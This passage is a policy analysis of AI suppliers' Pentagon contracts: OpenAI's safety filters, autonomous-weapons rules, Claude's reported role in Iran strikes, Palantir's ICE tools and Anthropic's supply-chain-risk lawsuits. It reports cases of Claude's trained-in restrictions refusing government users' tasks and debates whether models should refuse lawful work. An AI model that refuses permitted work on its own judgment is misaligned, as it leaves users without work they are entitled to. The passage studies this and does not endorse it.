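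A filter helps only if OpenAI is allowed to keep it on. If the safety stack blocks a lawful request, the contract's permission for "all lawful purposes" conflicts with OpenAI's "full discretion" over the stack, and no outsider has seen a clause that settles which prevails. Tillipman (2026) argues in another paper that OpenAI's control could restrict the Pentagon more in practice than the written bans Anthropic wanted. If so, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for requesting a power that it then gave to OpenAI. The anonymous critics in Astral Codex Ten also thought OpenAI's red lines could work only if its filters could block lawful uses, and found it strange that OpenAI had not published the clause guaranteeing those filters.

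Sam Altman's remarks to employees suggest he thinks the Pentagon only tolerates the filters. According to Tillipman, he hoped that good models would make the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, to say it would do whatever the government wanted. OpenAI may have complete discretion under the contract, but every refusal gives the Pentagon a reason to use another supplier.

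Cleared staff can understand context that a classifier cannot. An engineer working with an intelligence team might well notice that a "threat network" was a list of people who had attended a march. But OpenAI's embedded engineers are there to help the military use the system, and they see only the work they are assigned. An engineer who noticed a problem could not lawfully describe classified details to an uncleared manager. The engineer could go to the Pentagon's inspector general or the intelligence committees in Congress, but neither can enforce OpenAI's contract. A national security lawyer consulted by Astral Codex Ten was very sceptical that the Pentagon would let OpenAI's staff have a meaningful role in sensitive work.

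Under the 2025 prototype agreements, all four companies could receive "appropriate briefings on DoD operational missions and threats", along with test data and plans for adopting AI, according to The Intercept. They would also run exercises with the Pentagon and forecast the risks of their own models. A company could use this information to improve its products, but it would not learn from a general briefing that one headquarters had profiled a crowd. Heidy Khlaaf told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. OpenAI has a similar conflict when it looks for breaches by a large customer.

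A supplier knows even less if it sells through another company. Claude reached classified networks partly through Palantir's Maven Smart System, a military data and targeting platform. Tillipman notes that the model's developer may then depend on a separate commercial agreement with the intermediary, with different rights and remedies. The public is unlikely to fill these gaps. Poulson reports that other transaction agreements are exempt from disclosure on USASpending.gov, the government's main public spending site.

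OpenAI's page also mentions a working group in which the Pentagon planned to bring together AI companies, cloud providers and its own policy staff. The group could be useful for raising concerns early, but OpenAI describes it as a place for "ongoing dialogue" and doesn't mention a power to decide disputes.

### Whose law applies to a foreign customer?

If OpenAI sold its model to another government on the same terms, the references to US law would limit that government very little, since the Fourth Amendment and FISA restrain only American authorities. If the customer's own law applied instead, "all lawful purposes" would allow different things in different countries.

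The European Union's AI Act, the most detailed law for comparison, has banned certain practices since 2 February 2025, including some that remain lawful in much of the United States. Nobody may build a facial recognition database by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or security camera footage. Police may not use AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits. The Act also bans social scoring, which means rating people over time by their behaviour or personal characteristics and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did. A city government that gave residents loyalty scores and used them to allocate housing would break this rule. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

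An all-lawful-use term would therefore rule out more for a police force in Lyon than for one in Ohio. But the Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a public body or a private company. A French intelligence service could compile the same loyalty scores without breaching the Act. If the police then used the system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act would apply to that use. The European ban limits civilian agencies, but not the kind of military customer involved in the Pentagon dispute.

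Other European law still covers intelligence services. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk, but found that Britain's system violated the right to privacy, partly because nobody independent of the government had authorised the interception. British law now requires MI5, the domestic security service, to get a warrant before it keeps and examines a large set of personal data about people who are mostly of no interest to it. A minister issues the warrant, and a judicial commissioner must approve it. A lighter procedure covers data in which people have little expectation of privacy, but the movements of 8,000 protesters would probably not qualify. A US intelligence agency that bought the same records under an identical contract would need approval only from its own senior officials, not from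 a judge.

In some countries, a harmful use of AI can help enforce the law. Under Thailand's criminal code, insulting the king carries three to fifteen years in prison for each offence. A language model that can match anonymous posts to named people would help the police enforce this law, which Thai courts regularly apply. A supplier that had agreed to let the police use its model for any lawful purpose would have no contractual ground to object.

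## Which harmful military uses pass both the law and the red lines?

The US military can use an AI model to draw up a list of bombing targets for officers' approval without breaking US law or crossing Anthropic's or OpenAI's red lines. Both companies' red lines on weapons concern systems that attack without a human decision, so they permit this use if an officer approves each target, even after only a few seconds' thought.

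### Why the rules on autonomous weapons are mostly policy

No federal statute bans autonomous weapons, and years of talks at the United Nations have not produced a treaty against them. A Senate panel approved rules for them in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, but the rules would bind the Pentagon only if Congress enacted them. The law of war does apply to autonomous weapons, so attackers who use them must aim at military targets, take feasible steps to verify those targets, and avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. But these requirements do not clearly oblige a person to choose each target.

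The main US rules on autonomy in weapons are in a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09. Its latest public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Software may find, identify and rank possible targets for a semi-autonomous weapon, as long as the operator keeps control of the final selection.

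The directive bans neither kind. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the 2023 revision, said that it did not prohibit any particular weapon system, Breaking Defense (2023) reported. It sets conditions instead:

- The design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
- The weapon must pass realistic tests. It must also finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions.
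- Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it.

All the reviewers work for the Pentagon. One of the three at the development stage is Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who is also the Pentagon's negotiator with Anthropic. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the review, and neither do some supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against incoming weapons. The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons.

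The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not mean that a person must approve each strike. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the think tank CSIS, pointed out that the earlier version of the policy did not require a "human in the loop", and the 2023 version doesn't either. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for leaving the phrase ambiguous. Some flexibility is justified because a ship's crew under missile attack can't approve every shot its defensive guns fire. But the same phrase would let the Pentagon decide that an officer exercises enough judgment by releasing a drone over a large area to attack any tank it finds.

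Outsiders know little about how the Pentagon applies the directive. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects about a related but less binding set of "responsible AI" tenets. Four officials said their project's requirements did not match the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division that helps teach the tenets had filled three of its ten posts. These findings don't show that the Pentagon breaks the directive, but they give some reason to doubt that internal rules are enough.

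The directive may also change soon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days (until 3 September) to update it and required yearly reviews. As of early December no new version appears to be public, so the Pentagon has either missed the deadline or issued an update without publicising it.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks of rewriting its autonomous weapons policy so quickly. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (*Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, DefenseScoop, 2026). The Pentagon also wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to start operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term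 deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). That deadline will probably increase the pressure for quick approvals.

### OpenAI's clause depends on the directive

OpenAI's red line forbids using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The contract language OpenAI published is much narrower. It forbids using the system to "independently direct" autonomous weapons, and only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

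The directive, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, never uses the words "human control", so on a literal reading it never triggers the ban. A court would probably try to avoid that result by treating "human control" as a loose reference to "appropriate levels of human judgment". The clause would then forbid using OpenAI's models in weapons that don't allow for such judgment, which the directive already prohibits. On both readings, the clause permits the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models in an autonomous weapon that its senior officials have approved.

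The rest of the clause adds little. It bars the model from taking over other high-stakes decisions, but again only where existing rules require a person to approve them. It also requires rigorous testing before deployment, as the directive already does. So if the contract's promise on autonomous weapons holds, that is mostly because of how OpenAI supplies the model.

### Can a weapon be autonomous if its AI is in the cloud?

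OpenAI argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because the contract covers only cloud deployment, and such weapons would need "edge deployment", meaning a model installed on the weapon itself. This is partly right, because an enemy can jam a drone's connection and cut it off from a model in a distant data centre. Militaries want autonomy partly so that weapons can keep working when that happens.

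But a weapon with a working connection can take instructions from anywhere. American crews have flown armed drones by satellite from bases thousands of miles away for more than twenty years, and a cloud model could in principle replace the crew. Suppose the link and the model together take four seconds to respond to an image. A car travelling at 90 km/h moves 100 metres in that time, so the model could not steer a missile into it. The model could still direct an attack on a parked radar truck while the drone circled until the response arrived. It could also select the moving car as a target and have a simple tracking program on the drone follow it.

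This would be an autonomous weapon under the directive's definition, because no operator intervenes after activation. The definition does not depend on where the software runs. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further, arguing that the Pentagon should treat the software "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system itself. The definitions remain in dispute, as Tan (2026) explains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. OpenAI's cloud argument therefore rules out an important class of autonomous weapons, but not all.

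OpenAI could use its filters to block the remaining cases, if the Pentagon lets it. Trump's June memorandum, which came after OpenAI's published terms, makes that less certain. It directs national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that the military depends on. A filter that stops a drone attack is one way of preventing use. The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

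### A thousand targets in a day

Even a watertight ban on autonomous weapons would leave most military uses of AI open. The table compares four of them.

| Use | Senior review under the directive | OpenAI's weapons clause | Anthropic's red line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone finds and attacks vehicles by itself | Required, unless waived | Forbids it only where policy requires "human control" | Forbids it |
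| A cloud model picks the vehicles and a drone attacks them | Required, unless waived | Forbids it only where policy requires "human control" | Forbids it |
| A model ranks targets and an officer approves each one in 20 seconds | Not required | Permits it | Permits it |
| A model ranks targets and an officer studies each one for an hour | Not required | Permits it | Permits it |

The last two rows have the same answers, although the officer who takes 20 seconds can do little more than trust the model, while the other spends an hour looking at the evidence. Both officers satisfy a red line that requires only that a human decide.

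In the war with Iran, US Central Command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by 6 April, according to Manson and Chang (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike*. Its staff used Palantir's Maven Smart System, in which Claude and other AI tools help suggest "points of interest" and speed up decisions. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that warns about military AI, told the reporters that human approval could become little more than a "rubber stamp".

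The first day's total works out at one target every 86 seconds, but that does not prove that officers approved targets without properly reviewing them. If 50 officers had shared the work around the clock, each would have had more than an hour per target, and planners may have prepared many of the targets months earlier. The Pentagon has not published how long officers spent on each one. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran Project Maven, thought AI could give officers more time to think, but worried that they might use that time to make more decisions instead of better ones.

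### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign, missiles hit the Shajara Tayyiba elementary school in Minab, next to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian deaths in war, recorded at least 157 people killed, the vast majority of them children. Some other counts are higher.

There is strong evidence that the United States was responsible for the strike on the Minab school. The investigative group Bellingcat concluded from video and satellite images that a US Tomahawk missile had hit the area, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) notes that the New York Times reported the military's own inquiry had reached the same conclusion. As of June, however, the government had not officially admitted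 causing the deaths or released the inquiry. The Senate Armed Services Committee voted to limit Hegseth's travel funds until he released it, according to Amnesty International USA.

Claude's role in the strike is much less certain. Reporting indicates that Central Command used Claude in the campaign, through Maven. Nobody has publicly shown that Claude suggested the school as a target or processed any information about it. One account, *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*, attributes the strike to a Defense Intelligence Agency database that still listed the building as a military facility after it had become a school. If that is correct, human error may have caused the deaths, and they might have happened even without AI.

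It would also show how little human approval can add. An officer who checked the target against the same database would have found the same wrong entry. To catch the mistake, the officer would have needed other evidence, such as recent satellite images of the building, and enough time to examine that evidence.

No court or published official investigation has decided whether the strike was lawful. A deliberate attack on a school full of children would be a war crime, but Trump has said the strike was not "on purpose". A mistaken attack can be lawful if the attackers took feasible precautions and acted reasonably on the information they had. Relying on an old record without checking it might well fail that test, but judging this would require the facts in the unreleased inquiry.

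An all-lawful-use term might have permitted Claude's use even if the strike was illegal. The term in OpenAI's contract covers lawful *purposes*, and the Pentagon could argue that its purpose was to hit the base next door, a military target.

Amodei told Bloomberg in June that he did not know Claude's role in the strike. He called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen", but said that the use had not violated the company's policies because "a human makes the final decision". Amnesty International USA quotes him as saying that the strike did not cross Anthropic's "redlines", whether or not the military had used Claude.

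Amodei was probably right about what the red line covers, since Anthropic had never promised to prevent bad decisions by humans. He also argued that the strike illustrated why human control matters, and that military policy should be left to military decision-makers. But he did not know whether Claude was involved at all, so he couldn't have known from Anthropic's own records that a person had made a real decision about this target. He seems to have inferred it from the military's general practice. Anthropic's red line therefore depended on the Pentagon's assurance that officers approve targets, and it set no standard for how carefully they should do so.

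### Immigration enforcement through Palantir

Many agencies get AI models through an integrator, a company that builds other companies' models into its own product. Palantir brought Claude into Maven this way, and it also supplies the immigration agency ICE. The Department of Homeland Security's inventory of its AI uses, published in January 2026, lists a Palantir tool that uses language models to summarise and translate tips from the public for ICE. The inventory describes the models as commercially available but does not name their makers.

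The same month, the news site 404 Media reported on another Palantir tool, ELITE, which shows ICE officers a map of people they might deport, with a file on each person and a score for how likely their address is to be current. Some of the addresses come from the federal health department. In December 2025, a federal judge in California ruled that the government could lawfully give ICE basic details, including addresses, from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

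The harm is that immigrants may avoid taking a sick child to hospital for fear that the visit will lead ICE to their home. Supporters of the tools can reply that Congress made these people deportable, and that more accurate addresses mean fewer raids on the wrong house. The companies' red lines would probably not prevent this use. No weapon is involved, and an officer decides whom to arrest. A ban on surveillance of "U.S. persons", like the one in OpenAI's Pentagon contract, would not protect people in the country illegally.

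A developer that wanted to forbid such work would have to rely on Palantir to enforce the ban, because the developer could not tell from a request to translate a tip that ICE meant to use the translation to find someone.

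## Should a company set limits that the law does not, and can it?

An AI company that forbids a lawful use makes a rule that no legislature passed. The Pentagon objected to two such rules in Anthropic's terms. When Anthropic kept them, the government tried to cut it off from federal work and considerable private business. The courts agree that the Pentagon may buy its AI elsewhere, but they disagree about what else it may do to a supplier that refuses its terms.

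People in this dispute often confuse the claim that the law should forbid a use with the claim that a company should forbid it until the law does. A voter might want Congress to stop agencies from buying location data but not want Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to impose that ban by contract. Another might be content with the law and still think Anthropic can choose what it sells.

### Should elected officials decide?

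Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's main argument was about democracy. In a post of 27 February, reproduced in the August ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose". He wrote that the president and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The technology writer John Gruber (2026) also asked who sets defence policy: "Our democratically elected leaders, or the CEOs of corporate defense contractors?" In the appeals court's September opinion upholding the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that it was for the president and the secretary to decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026).

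Someone who distrusts Hegseth can still accept this argument, because voters can remove a president but not Amodei if he draws a red line in the wrong place. The next supplier's red lines may also be less popular. A company with different politics would have the same contractual right to refuse to let its model help defend Taiwan.

But the elected government includes Congress, which has never voted to let the Pentagon profile Americans from purchased data, though it has not forbidden it either. Gruber himself complained that Congress was absent from the affair. An all-lawful-use term treats the lack of a ban as permission. The democratic argument is a good reason for Congress to legislate, but a weaker one for suppliers to help the executive do whatever Congress has not prohibited.

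### Do commanders need a tool without limits?

Commanders have to know that a tool will work. Reuters reported that Judge Katsas took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) notes that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users.

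That is a good argument against unpredictable refusals, but the two red lines did not make Claude refuse requests. According to Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, the usage policy for military work was purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce it through the software, see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon deployed it. If an officer had broken the ban, Claude would still have answered, though Anthropic's lawyers might have objected much later. Lin also described a refusal that the government kept citing. It happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude instead of the government version, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

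By this standard, OpenAI's arrangement is less predictable than a written ban, which planners can read months before an operation. OpenAI accepted the lawful-purposes wording, but it says it controls filters that can block a request when an officer makes it.

The Pentagon's complaint about exceptions was stronger. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said in a court declaration that the company's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. Lin treated this as an offer of flexibility, which it probably was. But a commander cannot plan around an exception that depends on a phone call to the company, and a flat ban would have been easier to work with.

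Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive, speaking to a software vendor, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use, and Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop it. The appeals court still thought the episode had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. Clearer contract wording could have removed much of that doubt while keeping the red lines.

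### Are company limits accountable?

A company can change its own rules without anyone else's approval. OpenAI dropped its ban on military use in 2024, and Google dropped its weapons pledge in 2025. A company's next chief executive might impose stricter rules on an agency that relied on the present ones, or might just as easily drop rules that the public relied on for protection.

A signed contract protects the agency because the company cannot add restrictions on its own while the contract runs. But the company and the agency can agree to drop a red line without telling anyone, so the contract does not protect the public. This is a strong reason to prefer a statute to a red line, but it does not support an all-lawful-use term, because a red line that might later be dropped still does more than no red line.

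### Do other suppliers get a veto?

Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders on 24 February that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and that these vendors "would never hold any veto power over" it. Similarly, a company that makes missiles does not choose the targets. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute was the only outsider to file a brief on the government's side in the appeals court. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC*, Thayer (2026) writes that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business", but he objects to a vendor that stays in the supply chain and "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

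Suppliers do set limits. A helicopter's manufacturer, for example, specifies how much it can lift, and the army does not call that a veto. Amodei argued similarly in an email of 15 January that Anthropic's proposals came from its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, not from second-guessing the military.

This reply works well for autonomous weapons, since Anthropic's objection would weaken as Claude became more reliable. It works less well for surveillance. Anthropic did warn that Claude might gather more information about Americans than the user intended, but it worried mainly about surveillance that works as intended. A manufacturer that forbade the army to fly its helicopters over protests would have to defend that rule as a moral choice, unlike a load limit.

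Whether a supplier's refusal amounts to a veto depends on the alternatives, since a supplier without rivals can stop a mission by refusing. Commanders relied heavily on Claude in early 2026, so Hegseth's use of the word "veto" had some basis. By May, seven other suppliers had accepted lawful-use terms for classified work, and if Anthropic had refused, the Pentagon would have used another model.

### Why might a company go beyond the law?

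The German jurist Georg Jellinek called law the "ethical minimum" in 1878, and most people hold themselves to more than that. Sellers also set limits beyond the law. In 2016, the drug company Pfizer barred the use of its products in lethal injections and told distributors not to resell them to prisons for that purpose, although executions were lawful in many states. States still decided whether to execute people. They went on doing so with drugs from other sources, and Alabama began using nitrogen gas in 2024. A seller's refusal can make a lawful practice slower and more expensive, but it seldom ends it.

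This freedom has a limit in national security. At the February meeting, Hegseth also threatened to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to give priority to defence orders. The government never carried out the threat, so no court has decided whether the Act can force a company to drop its terms as well as fill an order.

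Anthropic also argued that the law lags behind technology. It told the Pentagon that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". This is hard to dispute, because the main privacy statute is old and a language model can now profile a million people cheaply.

But the lag is mainly an argument for changing the law, and it supports a company's own ban only as a stopgap. If Congress held hearings and then allowed the Pentagon to analyse purchased data under a warrant, with outside audits, Anthropic could still decline to take part, but it could no longer say that Congress had not considered the matter.

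Critics of the legality standard also point out that the customer interprets the law, as happened with the bulk collection of phone records. An agency's defenders could reply that a red line only shifts the interpreting to Anthropic, which would have an interest in reading "mass surveillance" its own way. They would be right, but this is a reason to write specific terms, because a lawyer has much less room to reinterpret a ban on analysing bulk data than a promise to act lawfully.

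The argument that the law alone should set limits seems a weak objection to companies that refuse some lawful uses, provided the government has other suppliers. It would be much stronger if only one company had a capable model, because that company's private rules would then work like public ones.

### Would it help if the model itself obeyed the law?

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues, argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be built to refuse to act illegally, even when the people they work for order it. The paper calls agents that obey their users without regard for the law "AI henchmen". Part of the concern is that a government has always needed human officials to carry out illegal orders, and some officials refuse. That check could disappear if AI agents replaced them.

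An all-lawful-use term also makes legality the test, but it stops the supplier from restricting lawful uses, while a law-following model stops the customer from carrying out unlawful ones. A government that sincerely wanted legality as its standard should welcome both. A contract that combined the lawful-use term with "minimal refusal rates" would provide only the limit on the supplier.

A law-following model would also address part of Katsas's worry. Anthropic trains Claude on a written constitution, which the D.C. Circuit described as including values such as individual privacy and political freedom. A model with those values might refuse a lawful task, while one that refused only illegal tasks would, in principle, do everything a commander was entitled to ask.

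The difficulty is deciding what is illegal. If the model defers to the agency's lawyers, it would have helped collect phone records in 2010. If it relies on its own reading of the law, commanders again have a tool that may refuse in the middle of an operation. O'Keefe and colleagues reduce the problem by concentrating on core parts of constitutional and criminal law. That would cover an order to torture a prisoner, which is plainly illegal. It helps less with surveillance, because the Fourth Amendment is as central as any part of the Constitution, but the Supreme Court is still divided over what counts as a search.

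Even a model that followed the law perfectly would not prevent lawful harms. If asked to profile the 8,000 protesters from purchased records, it would find no legal prohibition and write the profiles. The proposal is meant to prevent illegal conduct and leaves lawful harms to legislatures or other kinds of training.

In *Law Informs Code* (2022), John Nay gives a reason to accept that result. He argues that people disagree too much about ethics for it to guide AI, and that democratic law is the most legitimate statement of a society's values available. He concedes that law also reflects who has held political power. The data-broker gap, which Congress probably never chose, suggests that some of what the law permits does not express anyone's values.

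### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes at once. Challenges under each statute go to a different court, so Anthropic had to sue twice.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court (Judge Rita Lin) | D.C. Circuit, an appeals court (Judges Katsas, Rao and Henderson) |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, from 2010 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from 2018 |
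| Whose sabotage counts as a risk | That of "an adversary" | That of "any person" |
| First ruling | 26 March: Lin blocked the designation | 8 April: the court refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |

Lin also reviewed two public orders that went well beyond the designation. President Trump had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth had declared that no company doing business with the US military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

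In August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She read § 3252 as a law against covert attacks, such as malicious code hidden in a component, not against a supplier that openly insists on a contract term. Michael had argued in his memo that Anthropic sought an operational veto by restricting the military "beyond the limitations imposed by law", and that this met the statute's definition of a risk. Lin thought this reading would let the secretary designate anyone he found too arrogant or difficult to trust.

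The evidence for sabotage was also very weak. The government's reasons came from Michael's four-page memo, which he wrote after Hegseth had announced the result. The main concern was that Anthropic might disable Claude during a battle. By the summer the government had stopped defending that claim and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it. She found no sign that officials had considered milder measures, although the statute requires this.

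Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no fair chance to respond beforehand. She relied heavily on the government's own words. Hegseth had complained in his post of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown as Anthropic became more hostile "through the press". Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and it lost against several agencies that had taken only interim steps or none.

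The appeals court was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In its April order, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports. But it agreed to decide the case quickly.

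In September, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao upheld the designation under § 4713. They found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, citing its trained-in restrictions and the dispute over the overseas operation. On the First Amendment, they held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company favoured more regulation of AI. On fair procedure, they thought it was enough that the Pentagon notified Anthropic promptly and then let it respond. The 2018 statute allows an agency to delay notice when there is an urgent national security need.

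Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, reports that she based her dissent on the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. It says she argued that Anthropic *did* meet the definition, but this is almost certainly an error, since that was the majority's position.

### Do the rulings conflict?

The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible. A company that openly trains limits into its own product is not obviously an "adversary", but it is certainly a "person", and the 2018 law covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. The majority's reading is still open to doubt, because those words follow "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", which suggests that Congress meant hostile acts. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*,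 criticises the court for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own statements point to different threats.

The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile. Hegseth made both formal designations on 3 March, after the same negotiations. Lin found that he acted because of Anthropic's public statements, while the appeals court found that he acted because the company refused to sign the contract terms. Lin was also judging the two angry public orders, which explains only part of the difference. The distinction matters to other companies because, under the appeals court's approach, a supplier may campaign freely for red lines, but the First Amendment will not protect it from exclusion if it insists on them in a contract.

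On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the majority's rule gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending in mid-November, and the court does not appear to have ruled on it by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

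### How far can a buyer go?

Nobody in either case disputed that the Pentagon may stop buying from Anthropic. The litigation was about the steps that went further than that. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon to another supplier. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and her March order did not require it to keep using Claude.

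| Step against a supplier that refuses | Lin | D.C. Circuit | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop buying its AI | Lawful | Not in dispute | The Pentagon may do this |
| Keep its AI out of Pentagon systems, including contractors' work on them | Unlawful under § 3252 | Lawful under § 4713 | In force |
| Order every federal agency to stop using it | Unlawful | Outside the case | Lin's ruling forbids it |
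| Forbid military contractors to do any business with it | Unlawful | Outside the case | Lin's ruling forbids it |

The government conceded that no statute supported the last step, but Hegseth never withdrew the order, and the government's lawyers would not agree to an injunction against it.

The second step is the important one for future contracts. When a buyer walks away, the seller can still supply everyone else. The Pentagon can also stop its contractors from using the product on Pentagon work, which costs the seller much more. The law blog Notice & Comment points out that the Pentagon had ordinary ways to end the relationship but chose a rarely used supply chain law. The appeals court has now approved that choice, so a supplier that refuses an all-lawful-use term risks more than the contract under negotiation.

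### What refusal cost Anthropic, and what it taught its rivals

Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. These were the company's own forecasts, though the government offered nothing to rebut them. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the designation. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

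The damage was smaller than Anthropic had feared, at least while Lin's March order protected it. The government itself cited reports of the company's growing revenue in the spring. Officials also still wanted Anthropic's technology. In April, the company announced Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, and news outlets soon reported that the NSA was using it, although the agency's parent department had declared Anthropic a security risk in March.

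The September ruling probably raised the cost again. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor might well do so even for work the designation does not cover, because banning one model is simpler than tracking where employees may use it.

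The ruling also weakens the position of companies that accepted the lawful-use term. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the court has widened what counts as a supply chain risk and left contractors less certain where they stand. OpenAI has particular reason to worry because the majority relied partly on restrictions that stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and OpenAI's safety stack is designed to do much the same. OpenAI's case differs from Anthropic's because it accepted the term, but if its filters blocked a military task that the Pentagon considered lawful, the Pentagon could still cite the ruling against it.

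Suppliers seem to have lost bargaining power quickly during 2026. In early March, the Pentagon had just thrown out a supplier it depended on and needed replacements, and OpenAI obtained a ban on deliberate tracking with purchased data. When Google signed in late April, several companies were already willing to sign, which may be part of the reason it apparently accepted much softer wording. Sam Altman expected a rival to accept whatever the government wanted, and a supplier that expects this has little reason to hold out alone.

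The companies would have more leverage if they all refused the same uses. But an agreement among competitors to do so could raise antitrust problems, and each company would be tempted to break it for a large contract. Congress could impose the same limit on every supplier and every agency, and then no company would lose business by respecting it.

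## What would make legality a better test?

An all-lawful-use term becomes stricter whenever Congress passes a stricter law, without anyone renegotiating the contract. Several 2026 bills would have this effect, but none had become law by early December. A supplier that doesn't want to wait for Congress can write a contract that depends less on what the law allows.

Suppose an agency buys a year of phone location records for a city of 300,000 people. It then has an AI model write a profile of every resident, showing where they sleep, work and worship, and which political meetings they attend. No current statute clearly forbids either step, so a contract that only requires use to be lawful probably allows both.

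### Bills that would ban the purchase

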